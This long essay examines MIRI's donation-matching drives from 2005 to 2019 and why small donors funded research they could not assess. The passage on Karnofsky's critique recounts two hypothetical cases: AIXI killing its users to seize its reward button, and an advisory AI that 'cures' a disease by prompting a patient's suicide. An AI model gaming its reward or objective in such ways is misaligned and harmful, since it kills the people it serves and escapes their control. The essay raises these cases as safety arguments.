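Thiel's first match, in the winter of 2005–06, was dollar for dollar up to $100,000, and other donors gave enough to claim all of it within two months. In May 2007 the institute announced a $400,000 challenge. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described the challenge as funding a long-term research programme. The institute's own announcement, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, also mentioned education and outreach.

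Thiel supplied half of the 2007 matching money, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*. His half would have been up to $200,000, but the institute's tax returns show only $125,000 from him that year. Other donors may not have given enough to trigger the full match, or he may have paid part of his share in another year.

In a $100,000 challenge in 2010, donors could choose to fund particular projects, such as academic papers, but few did. *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge* shows that $78,455 went to the general fund and that donors fully funded only two papers.

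The Tallinn–Evans match opened on 21 December 2010 and ran for a month. MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) appealed to readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", meaning the most expected benefit to humanity per dollar. Donors gave enough to claim the full $125,000 in matching funds. MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) put the total at $250,000, about a third of what the institute had received in all of 2010.

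The next $125,000 challenge, in the summer of 2011, had 19 backers instead of two. They included Evans, PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek, a search start-up called Quixey, and several regular donors such as Mowshowitz and Schwall. In the winter of 2012–13, "several major donors" offered $115,000, and the institute moved the deadline from 5 to 20 January, according to *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012). Matching donors who agree to an extension probably want the charity to have the money.

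### Thiel's 3:1 offer

Thiel's winter 2013 match had the most complicated terms. He would match ordinary gifts 1:1 until 15 January 2014, but add $3 for every dollar from a "new large donor", which MIRI defined as someone who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least $5,000. Thiel would pay no more than $250,000 overall.

| Donor | Donor pays | Employer adds | Thiel adds | MIRI receives |
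|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has already given MIRI $5,000 | $5,000 | | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| New, just under the threshold | $4,999 | | $4,999 | $9,998 |
| New, at the threshold | $5,000 | | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| New, with an employer that matches gifts | $2,500 | $2,500 | $15,000 | $20,000 |

A new donor's 5,000th dollar was worth $10,002 to MIRI. The last row assumes that Thiel also matched the employer's half 3:1, as MIRI's appeal implied.

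At the 3:1 rate, seventeen new donors giving $5,000 each would have exhausted the $250,000 match. MIRI would then have had $335,000, including $85,000 from the donors. At 1:1, donors would have had to give $250,000 to claim the full match, and MIRI would have had $500,000. MIRI told supporters that it didn't expect to reach the cap unless many people used the 3:1 rate. It did reach the cap, but the appeal does not show how many new large donors MIRI found.

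The terms rewarded people for making one large gift instead of several small ones, and for committing future income, since a supporter could qualify by pledging $834 a month for six months. Someone who had already given $5,000 got a worse rate, so the offer was most useful for turning small donors into larger ones. Some of them might have given $5,000 over the next few years anyway, in which case MIRI received the money sooner, but not all of it was extra.

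A single new donor could have used up the whole match. Cryptocurrency donations were eligible for the 3:1 rate, and McCaleb's gift of XRP that winter was worth $525,000. MIRI reported his gift separately from the fundraiser, so the gift probably did not count towards the match.

### Would the large donors have given anyway?

Whether a match adds money depends on what happens to the matching funds nobody claims. If the large donor gives them to the charity anyway, the match only changes how the gift is presented. If the donor would keep them or spend them elsewhere, the match is counterfactual, meaning the charity receives the matching money only because other people gave. When several charities share a pool, any money one charity doesn't claim goes to the others.

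In December 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell explained why it would not offer matches in *Why you shouldn't let “donation matching” affect your giving*. It said that donors planning six-figure gifts would almost certainly have agreed to call them matches. But every donor it could think of would have given the money anyway, so telling other people they could double their gifts would have felt dishonest. GiveWell guessed that most matches used money that would have been donated anyway.

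The best evidence about MIRI comes from the summer of 2015, when it ran a drive without a match. Soares (2015) wrote in the announcement that "large donors who would normally contribute matching funds are donating to the fundraiser proper." At least some of MIRI's usual matching donors were therefore willing to give without any condition. He didn't name them, and his remark doesn't show what Thiel or Tallinn would have done without a match in earlier years.

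One backer of the summer 2011 match did make his gift depend on how much other donors gave. A LessWrong reader had asked what the 19 backers would do with unclaimed money, and whether they had signed an agreement to spend it on "a giant party". Guy Srinivasan, who had pledged $1,100 (less than 1% of the match), replied that if donors reached only 80% of the target, he would give 80% of his pledge and spend the rest on a party.

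Srinivasan later brought up his own case in a comment on GiveWell's post, saying that a truly conditional match felt "somewhat like extortion". Karnofsky agreed. He argued that if enough donors refused to respond to such offers, the people making them would have no reason to threaten to withhold the money and would just give it. A donor who responds gets more money for the charity now but encourages others to attach conditions to gifts they would have made anyway.

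Even when a match is strictly conditional, an individual gift may attract no extra money, because other donors may claim the full match anyway. In December 2017, the three poker players agreed to match up to $300,000 in gifts to MIRI, and donors had claimed it all by 27 December. The other donors to that drive gave about $2.2 million, more than seven times the cap. Buterin's ether alone was worth two and a half times the cap. Someone who gave $500 early that month almost certainly did not change how much the players gave to MIRI, though they could not have known this at the time.

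Thiel's match at his 2010 philanthropy event avoided this problem. According to Xconomy, he capped the match separately for each guest and organisation, so one guest's gift could not use up another's match.

| Drive | Who matched | Cap | Where unclaimed money would probably have gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Thiel | $100,000 | Unknown, though he gave again in 2007 |
| 2010–11 | Tallinn and Evans | $125,000 | MIRI, since both were committed supporters |
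| Summer 2011 | 19 backers | $125,000 | Mostly MIRI |
| 2013–14 | Thiel | $250,000 | Unknown |
| 2017 | Three poker players | $300,000 | Other charities in the same challenge |
| 2019 | Facebook | $7 million, shared | Other charities |

The entries for 2010 to 2017 are inferences from what the donors did at other times. Thiel's 2013 match is the hardest to classify. His foundation paid exactly $250,000 in 2014, but it would have done so whether or not he meant the condition seriously. His support was close to its end, so he is more likely than Tallinn to have kept any unmatched money, but he never said whether he would have.

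### Racing for a shared pool

The poker players' 2017 challenge covered ten charities, including MIRI, and its total grew from $1 million to $2 million. Donors gave to the charity they preferred and sent in a receipt. The players had already decided to give the money away, so the other donors mostly influenced which charities received it.

MIRI took part in three shared matches in 2018, which together with gifts from employers supplied about 37% of that winter's fundraiser. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* describes how each match worked. The largest was the poker players' new challenge, the Double Up Drive, which matched $229,000 of gifts to MIRI. One player, Aaron Merchak, had reserved $200,000 for MIRI and Raising for Effective Giving, so the charities working on poverty or animal welfare could not receive that money. When the main pool ran out a day early, another player, Martin Crowley,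 matched everything that came in on the last day.

WeTrust, a cryptocurrency company, used a formula that rewarded the number of donors more than the size of their gifts. Buterin had devised the model with the economists Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig. In its basic form, a charity's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. If sixteen people gave $1 each, the charity would receive 16², or $256, including $240 from the matching pool. A single gift of $16 would attract no matching money. In practice, the organiser scales the matching payments down to fit the pool.

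This suited MIRI, which had a small but enthusiastic following among people who owned ether. It received 64 qualifying donations, compared with 22 for the second-place charity, and took more than 91% of the matching money. But the pool was small, and the whole campaign brought MIRI only about $31,000.

Each year on the Tuesday after Thanksgiving, Facebook and PayPal matched donations 1:1, starting early in the morning, until a fixed pool ran out. In 2017 the $2 million pool lasted 86 seconds. In 2018 a $7 million pool ran out in the sixteenth second, by which time 11 of MIRI's donors had made 20 donations worth $40,072. Facebook matched at most $2,500 per donation and $20,000 per person, so donors did best by making several donations very quickly, and MIRI gave its supporters a sheet of tips.

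In 2019 the matching pool ran out in 14 seconds. Supporters gave MIRI $77,325 that day, and MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reported that $45,915 of it arrived in time to be matched. Donors who were a few seconds late gave the other $31,410, which was not matched.

The match brought MIRI an extra $45,915, since Facebook had no other reason to give it money. But Facebook would have spent its $7 million within seconds anyway, so other charities received $45,915 less. A commenter on GiveWell's post suggested valuing such a match by the difference in how much good the money does at the charity that gains it and the one that loses it. By this method, each matching dollar is worth 90 cents to a donor who thinks MIRI does ten times as much good per dollar as the other charity, and nothing to a donor who thinks they are equally good.

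### Do matches make people give more?

A match could still bring in extra money by persuading other people to give. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports the best-known test, which randomly assigned fundraising letters to 50,083 past donors to an American civil liberties charity. A third of them received an ordinary appeal. The others read that a fellow member would match their gift at 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1, with a cap of $25,000, $50,000, $100,000 or an unstated amount.

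| Offer | Share who gave | Donated per letter, without the match |
|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 |
| 1:1 | 2.1% | $0.94 |
| 2:1 | 2.3% | $1.03 |
| 3:1 | 2.3% | $0.94 |

Across all three rates, the match raised donations by 19% because more people gave; the average gift was no larger. The more generous rates worked no better than 1:1, and the size of the cap made no clear difference. The effect came almost entirely from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where donations per letter rose 55%.

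Later experiments gave mixed results. List (2008), in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, reported on an experiment with Daniel Rondeau that sent letters to 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Announcing that someone had already made a large gift raised donations, but offering to match donations did not. Karlan, List and Shafir (2011), in *Small matches and charitable giving*, wrote to almost 20,000 past donors and found only weak evidence that matching helped. Some offers reduced giving, for example when the letter suggested a $75 gift and the match paid less than a dollar for each dollar donated. Epperson and Reif (2019), in their review *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*, found that matching increased what donors themselves gave in most field experiments, by 39% and 50% in two cases, but had no significant effect in others.

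*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest summary, combining 137 estimates from 26 papers. Its average for matching implies that a 1:1 match raises a charity's receipts by about 122%. That figure includes the matching money, which would double receipts even if donors gave the same amount as before. Donors' own gifts would rise by only about 11%. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers found signs that studies with weak results were less likely to be published.

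These figures allow a rough estimate for the Tallinn–Evans challenge, in which other donors gave at least $125,000. If the match raised their giving by 11% to 19%, they would have given $105,000 to $113,000 without it, so the match brought in an extra $12,000 to $20,000 from them. That was the whole gain if Tallinn and Evans would have given their share anyway. If the two would otherwise have kept their money, the total gain was about $140,000.

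MIRI's donors were unlike the people in these experiments, so the estimate could be much too high or much too low. Karlan and List left out anyone who had ever given more than $1,000, and the match worked best on people whose earlier gifts were below $35. MIRI depended on people who gave thousands of dollars and thought hard about the effect of each dollar. In its review of the 2019 fundraiser, MIRI suggested that having only one counterfactual match, compared with three in 2018, may have discouraged its "more leverage-sensitive supporters". The research is also of little use for judging Thiel's 3:1 offer, because Clochard and colleagues excluded matches that apply only above a threshold.

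A match may also lead donors to give sooner without giving more. Karlan and List counted only donations that arrived within a month. They also describe an experiment by Stephan Meier with students in Zurich, in which those offered a match gave less in the long run than those who were not.

### Did the appeals mislead donors?

In its winter 2012 appeal, the institute offered readers a chance to "double your impact", which it changed to "double or quadruple" in the 2013 appeal. If the large donor would have given anyway, these claims were false in the sense that mattered to readers who wanted to know what their money caused. During the summer 2011 drive, one reader had complained on LessWrong that the institute was creating an artificial sense of urgency, but still donated.

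In *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who writes about effective giving, suggested that donors should let a match influence them only if the funder is willing to match gifts to any charity. The matches from Thiel, Tallinn and the poker players do not meet this standard. Many employers' matches do, and MIRI's supporters obtained more than $62,000 from their employers during the 2018 drive.

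Other critics objected even to matches with a real condition, because the matcher and the donor both claim credit for the same money. Suppose charity A does 5 units of good per dollar and charity B does 3. Two donors with $1,000 each would do 10,000 units of good by giving to A. But if one offers to match the other's gift to B, each may reason that their $1,000 causes B to receive $2,000. That would do 6,000 units of good, more than the 5,000 their own $1,000 would do at A. So both give to B, and together they do only 6,000 units. Readers of MIRI's donor list could double count donations in the same way.

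Defenders of matching replied that it has benefits other than leverage. Vipul Naik argued in a comment on GiveWell's post that small donors benefit from a large donor's vetting of the charity, though an unconditional gift would be at least as good a sign of confidence. Another commenter, who regularly set up matches, said that their success had always led to a larger gift than originally planned. In *Participating in Donation Matching*, Kaufman defended taking part in matches, arguing that most people enjoy giving together and don't care whether the matching money would have been given anyway, and that a charity can be honest with anyone who asks. His defence is weaker for MIRI than for most charities, because many of MIRI's supporters did care.

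It is hard to run an honest donation match. In 2020 GiveWell tried to offer a "true" match by checking each matching donor's past giving and accepting only as much matching money as other people's donations claimed. Kaufman objected in *GiveWell Donation Matching* that GiveWell was still essentially taking the donor's word. The philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out that even a true match does no extra good if the matching donor would otherwise have given to an equally good charity.

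### Why small gifts had a legal value

Large donors did have one good reason to make their gifts depend on small ones. Small gifts count towards the one-third of support that MIRI normally needs from the public, while a large donor's gifts count only up to the 2% limit. A charity that falls below a third can still qualify if it has at least 10% and shows the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that it is organised to attract public support. If it keeps failing to qualify, the IRS treats it as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules and usually offers donors smaller tax deductions.

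Suppose a charity receives $2.5 million over five years. Three rich donors give $600,000 each, and many small donors give the other $700,000. The 2% limit is $50,000, so the rich donors' gifts add only $150,000 to public support. Public support is therefore $850,000, or 34% of the total, and the charity passes.

If one of the rich donors gives another $300,000, the total rises to $2.8 million and the limit to $56,000. Public support is then $868,000, or 31%, so the gift drops the charity below the one-third threshold. The charity needs about $90,000 more from small donors to get back to one third. In this example, each extra dollar from a small donor lets the charity accept about $2.66 more from the rich donors while staying at one third.

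A 1:1 match fits these rules well, because at least half of the money it raises counts as public support if the other donors stay under the limit. A 3:1 match is riskier for a charity close to the minimum share of public support, because if a new donor gives $5,000 and Thiel adds $15,000, only a quarter of the money is certain to count. MIRI received about $5 million in contributions from 2010 to 2014, which would put the limit near $100,000 per donor, so most of Thiel's $250,000 would not have counted.

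When the LessWrong reader asked why the backers of the 2011 match would withhold their money, another commenter quoted a passage about this test, written in the institute's name. According to the passage, the institute was "running short on public support", and small donations allowed it to accept more from its major supporters. The passage may have been out of date, because it describes a four-year test and the IRS had moved to five years in 2008. But it shows that at some point the institute needed small donations to help it meet the test, as well as for the money itself. None of the matching donors is known to have given this as a reason.

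### The drives of 2014 to 2016

In May 2014 MIRI took part in SV Gives, a 24-hour online fundraiser for charities in Silicon Valley that offered matching money and prizes. It then tried a different way of persuading people to give. For the summer 2015 drive, Soares set out what MIRI would do at five levels of funding:

| Target | What MIRI planned |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Hire one to three more researchers |
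| $500,000 | Grow to ten core researchers and perhaps hire specialists in type theory, a branch of logic used to verify software |
| $1.5 million | Recruit leading mathematicians from around the world |
| $3 million | Strengthen basic operations, hold conferences and build reserves |
| $6 million | Start a second research team with a different approach |

In 2015, MIRI told donors what more money would buy instead of promising to double their gifts. It raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400, and called the drive its biggest fundraiser so far. Thiel's drive could have raised at most $500,000, including both the matched gifts and the matching money. The difference may partly reflect public attention to AI safety, which was far greater in 2015 than in 2013, but MIRI clearly did not need a match to raise a large sum. A second drive that winter raised roughly $330,000 before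 the end of the year, meeting its first target of $150,000 but not its second of $450,000.

The autumn 2016 drive also had no large matching donor. MIRI asked for $750,000 and received $589,248 from 251 donors, after warning that a few of its regular supporters were giving less than usual. Other people made up the missing $160,000 in November and December, so the deadline affected when the money arrived more than how much MIRI received.

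## Why did small donors pay for research they could not check?

Most of MIRI's small donors never explained their gifts in public. The evidence comes from a few who did, from people who urged others to give, and from critics who argued with them. Most of these writers knew MIRI's ideas well, and some knew its staff, so their reasons may be better than those of a typical donor who gave $100.

### How small a chance is worth paying for?

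In the early years, supporters mostly pointed to how much was at stake. In a comment on a 2010 GiveWell post, Paul Crowley asked how any charity that helps people alive today could match one that reduced the risk of extinction even slightly. He wrote that donors did not need to be confident of success, as long as the expected reduction in risk was more than negligible.

Karnofsky heard a more extreme version of this argument. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls that most MIRI supporters he met argued that "even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity". This is a critic's summary, and Crowley's comment was more careful.

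In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already described the problem with the extreme version of this argument. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Each extra arrow repeats the previous operation, so 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. The number with four arrows is far larger still, but takes only a few symbols to write. If a reasoner gives simpler stories higher probabilities, the probability of the stranger's story cannot shrink as fast as the number of victims grows, so the product of the two outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky had no solution, but he said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

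The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the story into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which Pascal hands over his wallet. A later paper, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, is closer to a charity appeal. Its mugger wants a free pint and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

Some invented figures show why the size of the probability matters. Suppose MIRI's whole programme costs $50 million and either saves all 7 billion people alive around 2011 or achieves nothing. Suppose also that a good malaria charity saves a life for $5,000.

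| Chance that the programme prevents extinction | Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | Cost per life | Cost per life, counting 10 million billion future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 million | $0.71 | Far below one cent |
| One in a million | 7,000 | About $7,100 | Half a cent |
| One in a billion | 7 | About $7.1 million | $5 |

If the probability is 1%, MIRI does 7,000 times as much good per dollar as the malaria charity, even counting only people already born. If it is one in a billion, MIRI does about 1/1,400 as much. MIRI could then do more good than the charity only if the donor also counts an enormous number of people who may never exist, and the result would depend almost entirely on a guess about how many there will be. The same reasoning could favor any cause whose supporters claim it will affect the distant future.

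In either case, a single gift is very unlikely to decide the outcome. In the 1% example, $1,000 pays for a fifty-thousandth of the programme and has a one in 5 million chance of deciding the outcome. Yudkowsky argued that this does not make the gift a mugging, because any large effort can be divided into small parts. A gift is suspicious when the whole effort has almost no chance of success.

Nick Beckstead, who later worked for Open Philanthropy, made a similar point to Karnofsky in the 2010 comments. A voter in an American swing state has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people think that makes voting there foolish. A one in 10 million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point equals an expected reduction of one in a billion, and Beckstead believed that a lifetime of effective donations could achieve this. He admitted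 that the comparison was imperfect, since millions of other people vote and very few worked on preventing extinction.

Karnofsky replied that he did not object to low probabilities in themselves, and would pay to prevent a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He used "Pascal's Mugging" for cases where he had no sense of the probability at all and kept it above zero only because his mind could not handle a small enough number. He felt that way about MIRI's chance of success, but added that someone confident the chance exceeded 0.01% would reach a different conclusion.

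MIRI agreed with Holden Karnofsky that the case for its work should not rest on a tiny probability of a large impact. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wrote in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that the probability was "not tiny". Yudkowsky said people who worked on extinction should not argue from tiny probabilities, because the conclusion then becomes insensitive to facts. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* describes the usual defence, which is that AI safety work has something more like a 1% chance of making an impact than an astronomically small one.

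This defence succeeds only if the 1% is roughly right, and nobody had measured it. On GiveWell's blog in August 2011, Karnofsky gave a statistical reason to distrust such guesses. The less reliable an estimate is, the closer a donor's expectation should stay to what is typical for charities. Suppose charities typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, give or take 1, and someone estimates that a particular charity does 10 units, give or take 10. The standard method weights each figure by one over the square of its uncertainty, which produces a combined estimate of 1.09 units. If the charity's estimate is instead 1,000, give or take 1,000, the combined estimate falls to 1.001, so the donor has less reason to give despite the larger claim.

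*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* replies that the uncertainty need not grow in step with the estimate, and that several independent observations can support a high estimate even if it seemed unlikely at first. This is correct, but MIRI's donors lacked such observations.

Some people who accepted the argument about stakes still didn't give. *People neglect small probability events* quotes the mathematician John Baez, who agreed that some organisation like MIRI probably offered more expected good than his other options. He said finding one he trusted would take him a while, and he had not done the work.

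### Karnofsky's advice not to give

According to Timelines, Karnofsky explained on LessWrong on 11 May 2012 why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI. Many of MIRI's small donors spent their time on the site, and he addressed them directly.

He had three objections to the plan. First, he thought even a successful Friendly AI project would probably end in disaster. If a team proved its AI's goals safe, had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the proof, and then switched on an all-powerful AI, he put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them on a small scale first. Second, he thought MIRI ignored the difference between an "agent" that acts and a "tool" that only advises, which he had already discussed with Tallinn. Third, because AI might develop in so many ways, he saw a greater than 90% chance that MIRI's distinction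 between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* reproduces the part of his post about the organisation, which matters more for donors who could not follow the research because they had to judge the staff instead. Karnofsky thought the visible signs were poor. MIRI had few endorsements from impressive people. He had never seen Thiel or Kurzweil publicly agree with its specific views, and their speeches made him think they disagreed. It set no clear targets and spent most of its time on things other than AI or theory. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but compared them to good essays about basketball, which do not show that the writer can play.

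Karnofsky advised people who cared about extinction to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations until the donor recommends a charity. He thought withholding money would do more for MIRI's mission than giving it, because it would give MIRI a reason to improve.

Muehlhauser conceded most of the criticisms of MIRI. Before September 2011, he wrote, it had no strategic plan, no working donor database and almost no record of what its main projects cost. It now had all three, and expected to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He said it lacked impressive endorsements because it had not tried very hard to get them. He also admitted that MIRI's staff, including himself, had often overestimated their own rationality.

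He defended the years of outreach as a necessary first stage. A research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and very able mathematicians who cared about the risk, and MIRI had to build a community before it could get either. One reader asked how a donor could know that this would not end up "funding a bunch of movement-building leading to no real progress". MIRI could not prove otherwise until it tried the research.

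Yudkowsky answered the objection about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that an AI that only gives advice would need nearly the same safety research, because advice can also go wrong. In an example he borrowed from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that death is certain and near, the patient dies by suicide, and by the system's measure the disease is gone at no cost. People also cannot always check advice before acting on it. If a system recommends a DNA sequence to produce a cure for cancer, its users may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted.

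He also disputed the claim that nearly all software only gives advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without needing their owners' approval. People notice the programs that require their input, but these are a small minority.

Yudkowsky's last point was a general argument for funding specialists. To compare the dangers of different designs, he argued, somebody has to work out from the mathematics what each would do in the world. As evidence he cited AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal AI agent. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter realised after talking to MIRI's staff that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of the button that gives it rewards. If Yudkowsky's account is right, MIRI's staff found a flaw in an outsider's design and persuaded him of it, which is better evidence of skill than popular essays are. It is weaker evidence that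 they could build a design without flaws.

Karnofsky later came to agree partly with MIRI's view of tools and agents. He came to think that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. He had also once expected that people would be able to see how a system reaches its conclusions, but he came to think modern methods made this very hard.

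His post does not seem to have reduced donations. MIRI's receipts rose from $0.66 million in 2011 to $1.01 million in 2012. One LessWrong reader found the post very persuasive and said they had often heard on the site before then that giving to MIRI was a good idea. Another thought most readers already had the same criticisms. The post may have put off some potential donors, but others made up for them.

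### The theft as a test of trust

Karnofsky also raised the theft of $118,803 that MIRI discovered in November 2009, equal to 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. He thought a loss that large in such a small organisation was a major failure of hiring or financial control, and he complained that MIRI had never published a satisfactory account of it. According to Timelines, two former employees took the money, and an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, uncovered the theft. MIRI then hired her as its chief compliance officer.

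Muehlhauser blamed weak monitoring of the accounts. By 2012 MIRI had obtained court judgments to recover much of the money and was seeking the rest.

In the discussion under his reply, one reader described telling a friend who was studying accounting about the event. The friend said he would never give to an organisation without independently audited accounts. Muehlhauser answered that audits were expensive and that MIRI first needed a bookkeeper, but promised that anyone worried could set a donation aside for an audit.

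Muehlhauser also said that many charities never report such thefts, because donors punish the loss and give no credit for honesty. He knew of one that had lost more than MIRI and told nobody. In another reply, someone at MIRI said the board had discussed the support it expected to lose and decided to report the theft anyway, partly because it owed donors honesty and partly because charities that keep quiet leave embezzlers free to steal from others. One reader answered that MIRI should still be held accountable, even though it had told the truth.

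Both readings are reasonable. The theft was evidence that MIRI managed money badly, but its decision to report the loss was evidence that it would tell donors bad news. Honesty mattered more than financial management for research that outsiders could not follow, because donors depended on MIRI's own reports on its progress.

### Does finding a problem predict solving it?

In December 2019, Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, gave the clearest statement of trust in MIRI's judgement. He had recommended donating to MIRI for several years without understanding its technical work. He had read much of the philosophy behind that work and found it coherent. The same philosophy had led MIRI to recognise AI as a threat to human survival well before most people did, so he expected MIRI to act sensibly in the areas he understood less well. MIRI's papers had mostly confused him. Only *Embedded Agency*,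 which began to appear in late 2018, gave him a sense of what the research was about.

Yudkowsky had invited donors to judge him by his writings. In the discussion of Karnofsky's critique, he wrote that if his work on AI, decision theory and rationality had not convinced people that he could identify good mathematical problems, they should probably fund the Center for Applied Rationality instead. He claimed only to be good at choosing problems, which is more like noticing a danger than solving problems is.

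Noticing a problem early is some evidence that a group can solve it, but how much this should persuade a donor depends on how rare that ability is. Suppose 10% of research groups could solve a problem like alignment, and 30% of those would have noticed it early, compared with 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 groups, 30 capable ones and 90 others would have noticed it, so a group that noticed it has a 25% chance of being capable. If only 1% of groups could solve it, that chance falls to about 3%. MIRI described the problem as extremely hard, so the lower figure seems more realistic.

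MIRI's record of foresight was also mixed. Its founders believed early on that a smarter AI would be a more moral one. Yudkowsky deserves credit for giving up that belief, but a donor who judges him by his correct predictions should also consider this mistake.

Pace trusted MIRI for a narrower reason, which holds up better. He thought its leaders cared about saying things that were literally true, and MIRI's annual reports on its own progress were among his main evidence. He was right to expect honesty from them, since MIRI later told its supporters that its leaders had lost hope in the newer research.

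### Were there really no other judges?

A donor who can't assess a medical trial can rely on regulators, journals and doctors. Pace said he never thought there were comparable experts on AI risk. He thought academia was slow and confused about the problem, and that a field making progress was very unlikely to conclude that it ought to stop. Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI was not a major factor in his decision to donate.

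Karnofsky began with the opposite assumption but ended up with a view close to Pace's. In 2012 he assumed that experts existed and that their silence meant they had strong arguments against MIRI. He changed his mind after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues mostly hadn't thought about the question, or feared they would look unserious if they discussed it. Then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made arguments similar to MIRI's and received a respectful hearing, though Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the issues than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

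This supports the donors on whether AI was dangerous, but people outside MIRI could still assess its mathematics. Logicians could check the proofs, and philosophers could examine the decision theory. *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in its field, accepted a MIRI paper on decision theory in 2019. That year, two academic philosophers also published critical analyses of functional decision theory. A few outsiders had followed the research closely. By Pace's account, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the computer engineer Wei Dai had said, in effect, that they did not see why the research would work.

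Pace did not think their doubts settled much, because neither could prove that the approach would fail. That standard is too high for critics, since nobody can prove that a line of research will never be useful. A donor has to decide without proof either way.

Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, went further and argued that outside evaluation might do harm. In a 2016 comment on another donor's post, she said that AI safety had no agreed framework. In such a field, she argued, a new idea starts as one researcher's vague thought, becomes an intuition that a few colleagues share, and only much later turns into a result that everyone recognises as valuable. If researchers must satisfy funders at every stage, she said, they will choose questions that are easy to explain. She thought secure funding would probably make the typical researcher less productive but the best results more valuable,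 and that most of the value lay in the best results.

Her argument is the most direct defence of paying for research that donors can't check, but a group making no progress could make the same argument. Salamon partly addressed this concern by distinguishing between explaining existing research, which she favoured, and choosing research because it will be easy to explain. Even existing research could be hard to explain in writing. A commenter who had attended a MIRI workshop on decision theory had promised to write up one of the ideas he learned there, but found that he could describe it at a party and not on paper. He wrote that much of what MIRI knew seemed to be "folklore".

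### Giving without full agreement

Salamon was commenting on a post by Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician who worked in effective altruism. He first gave to MIRI in 2016 because the rest of the field had changed. He did not fully endorse MIRI's approach, and his opinion of it was much the same as before.

Two or three years earlier, he had thought it more urgent to connect AI safety with mainstream AI research. By 2016 other people were doing that, and he believed they lacked researchers more than money. MIRI could find people to hire and had just missed its fundraising target. He guessed that this made an extra dollar 5 to 20 times more useful at MIRI, relative to other technical safety work, than a comparison of the research alone would suggest. No research programme had convinced him, so he wanted the field to try several, and MIRI's share of the total was shrinking.

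He had also talked with MIRI's researchers for about three years. He thought their failure to explain some of their ideas counted against them, because correct ideas are usually easier to explain. But they had once failed repeatedly to convey something to him and then succeeded more than a year later. He had believed that decision theory was largely irrelevant to AI safety, but now he saw ways it might matter. He also rejected Karnofsky's idea of withholding money to make MIRI improve, which seemed uncooperative to him. He preferred to give and tell MIRI his concerns.

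Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI and worked at Open Philanthropy by then, commented that he too had donated that year, for strikingly similar reasons.

This is the best of the donors' arguments, because it requires only that the approach had some chance of success and that too little money was going into it. But in 2017 MIRI received nearly three times as much as it spent, so the shortage that Cotton-Barratt described had disappeared within a year. People who gave because of that shortage in 2018 or 2019 were relying on an outdated argument, unless they thought MIRI could use a much larger budget well.

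### An amateur analyst's reviews

From 2016, a writer under the pseudonym Larks tried to give donors some of the evidence they lacked. Each December, Larks read a large part of the year's AI safety research, summarised the papers by organisation, and compared each organisation's output with its budget. Larks likened the job to GiveWell's work on health charities and to a securities analyst's work on companies.

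Larks counted papers and mostly ignored outreach, because it was too hard to say who deserved credit for growing public interest. To judge how urgently an organisation needed money, Larks divided its cash and promised grants by the part of next year's budget that regular funders had not already covered. Larks thought about a year's reserves should be enough, because larger reserves left money idle and freed an organisation from having to convince donors of its value.

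The review for 2019 gives figures for MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group that studies threats to civilisation.

| | MIRI | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2019 | $6.0M | $2.0M | $0.25M |
| Reserves, in years | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Works it led that Larks summarised | 2 | 6 | 3 |
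| Of these, works Larks called excellent | 1 | 2 | 0 |

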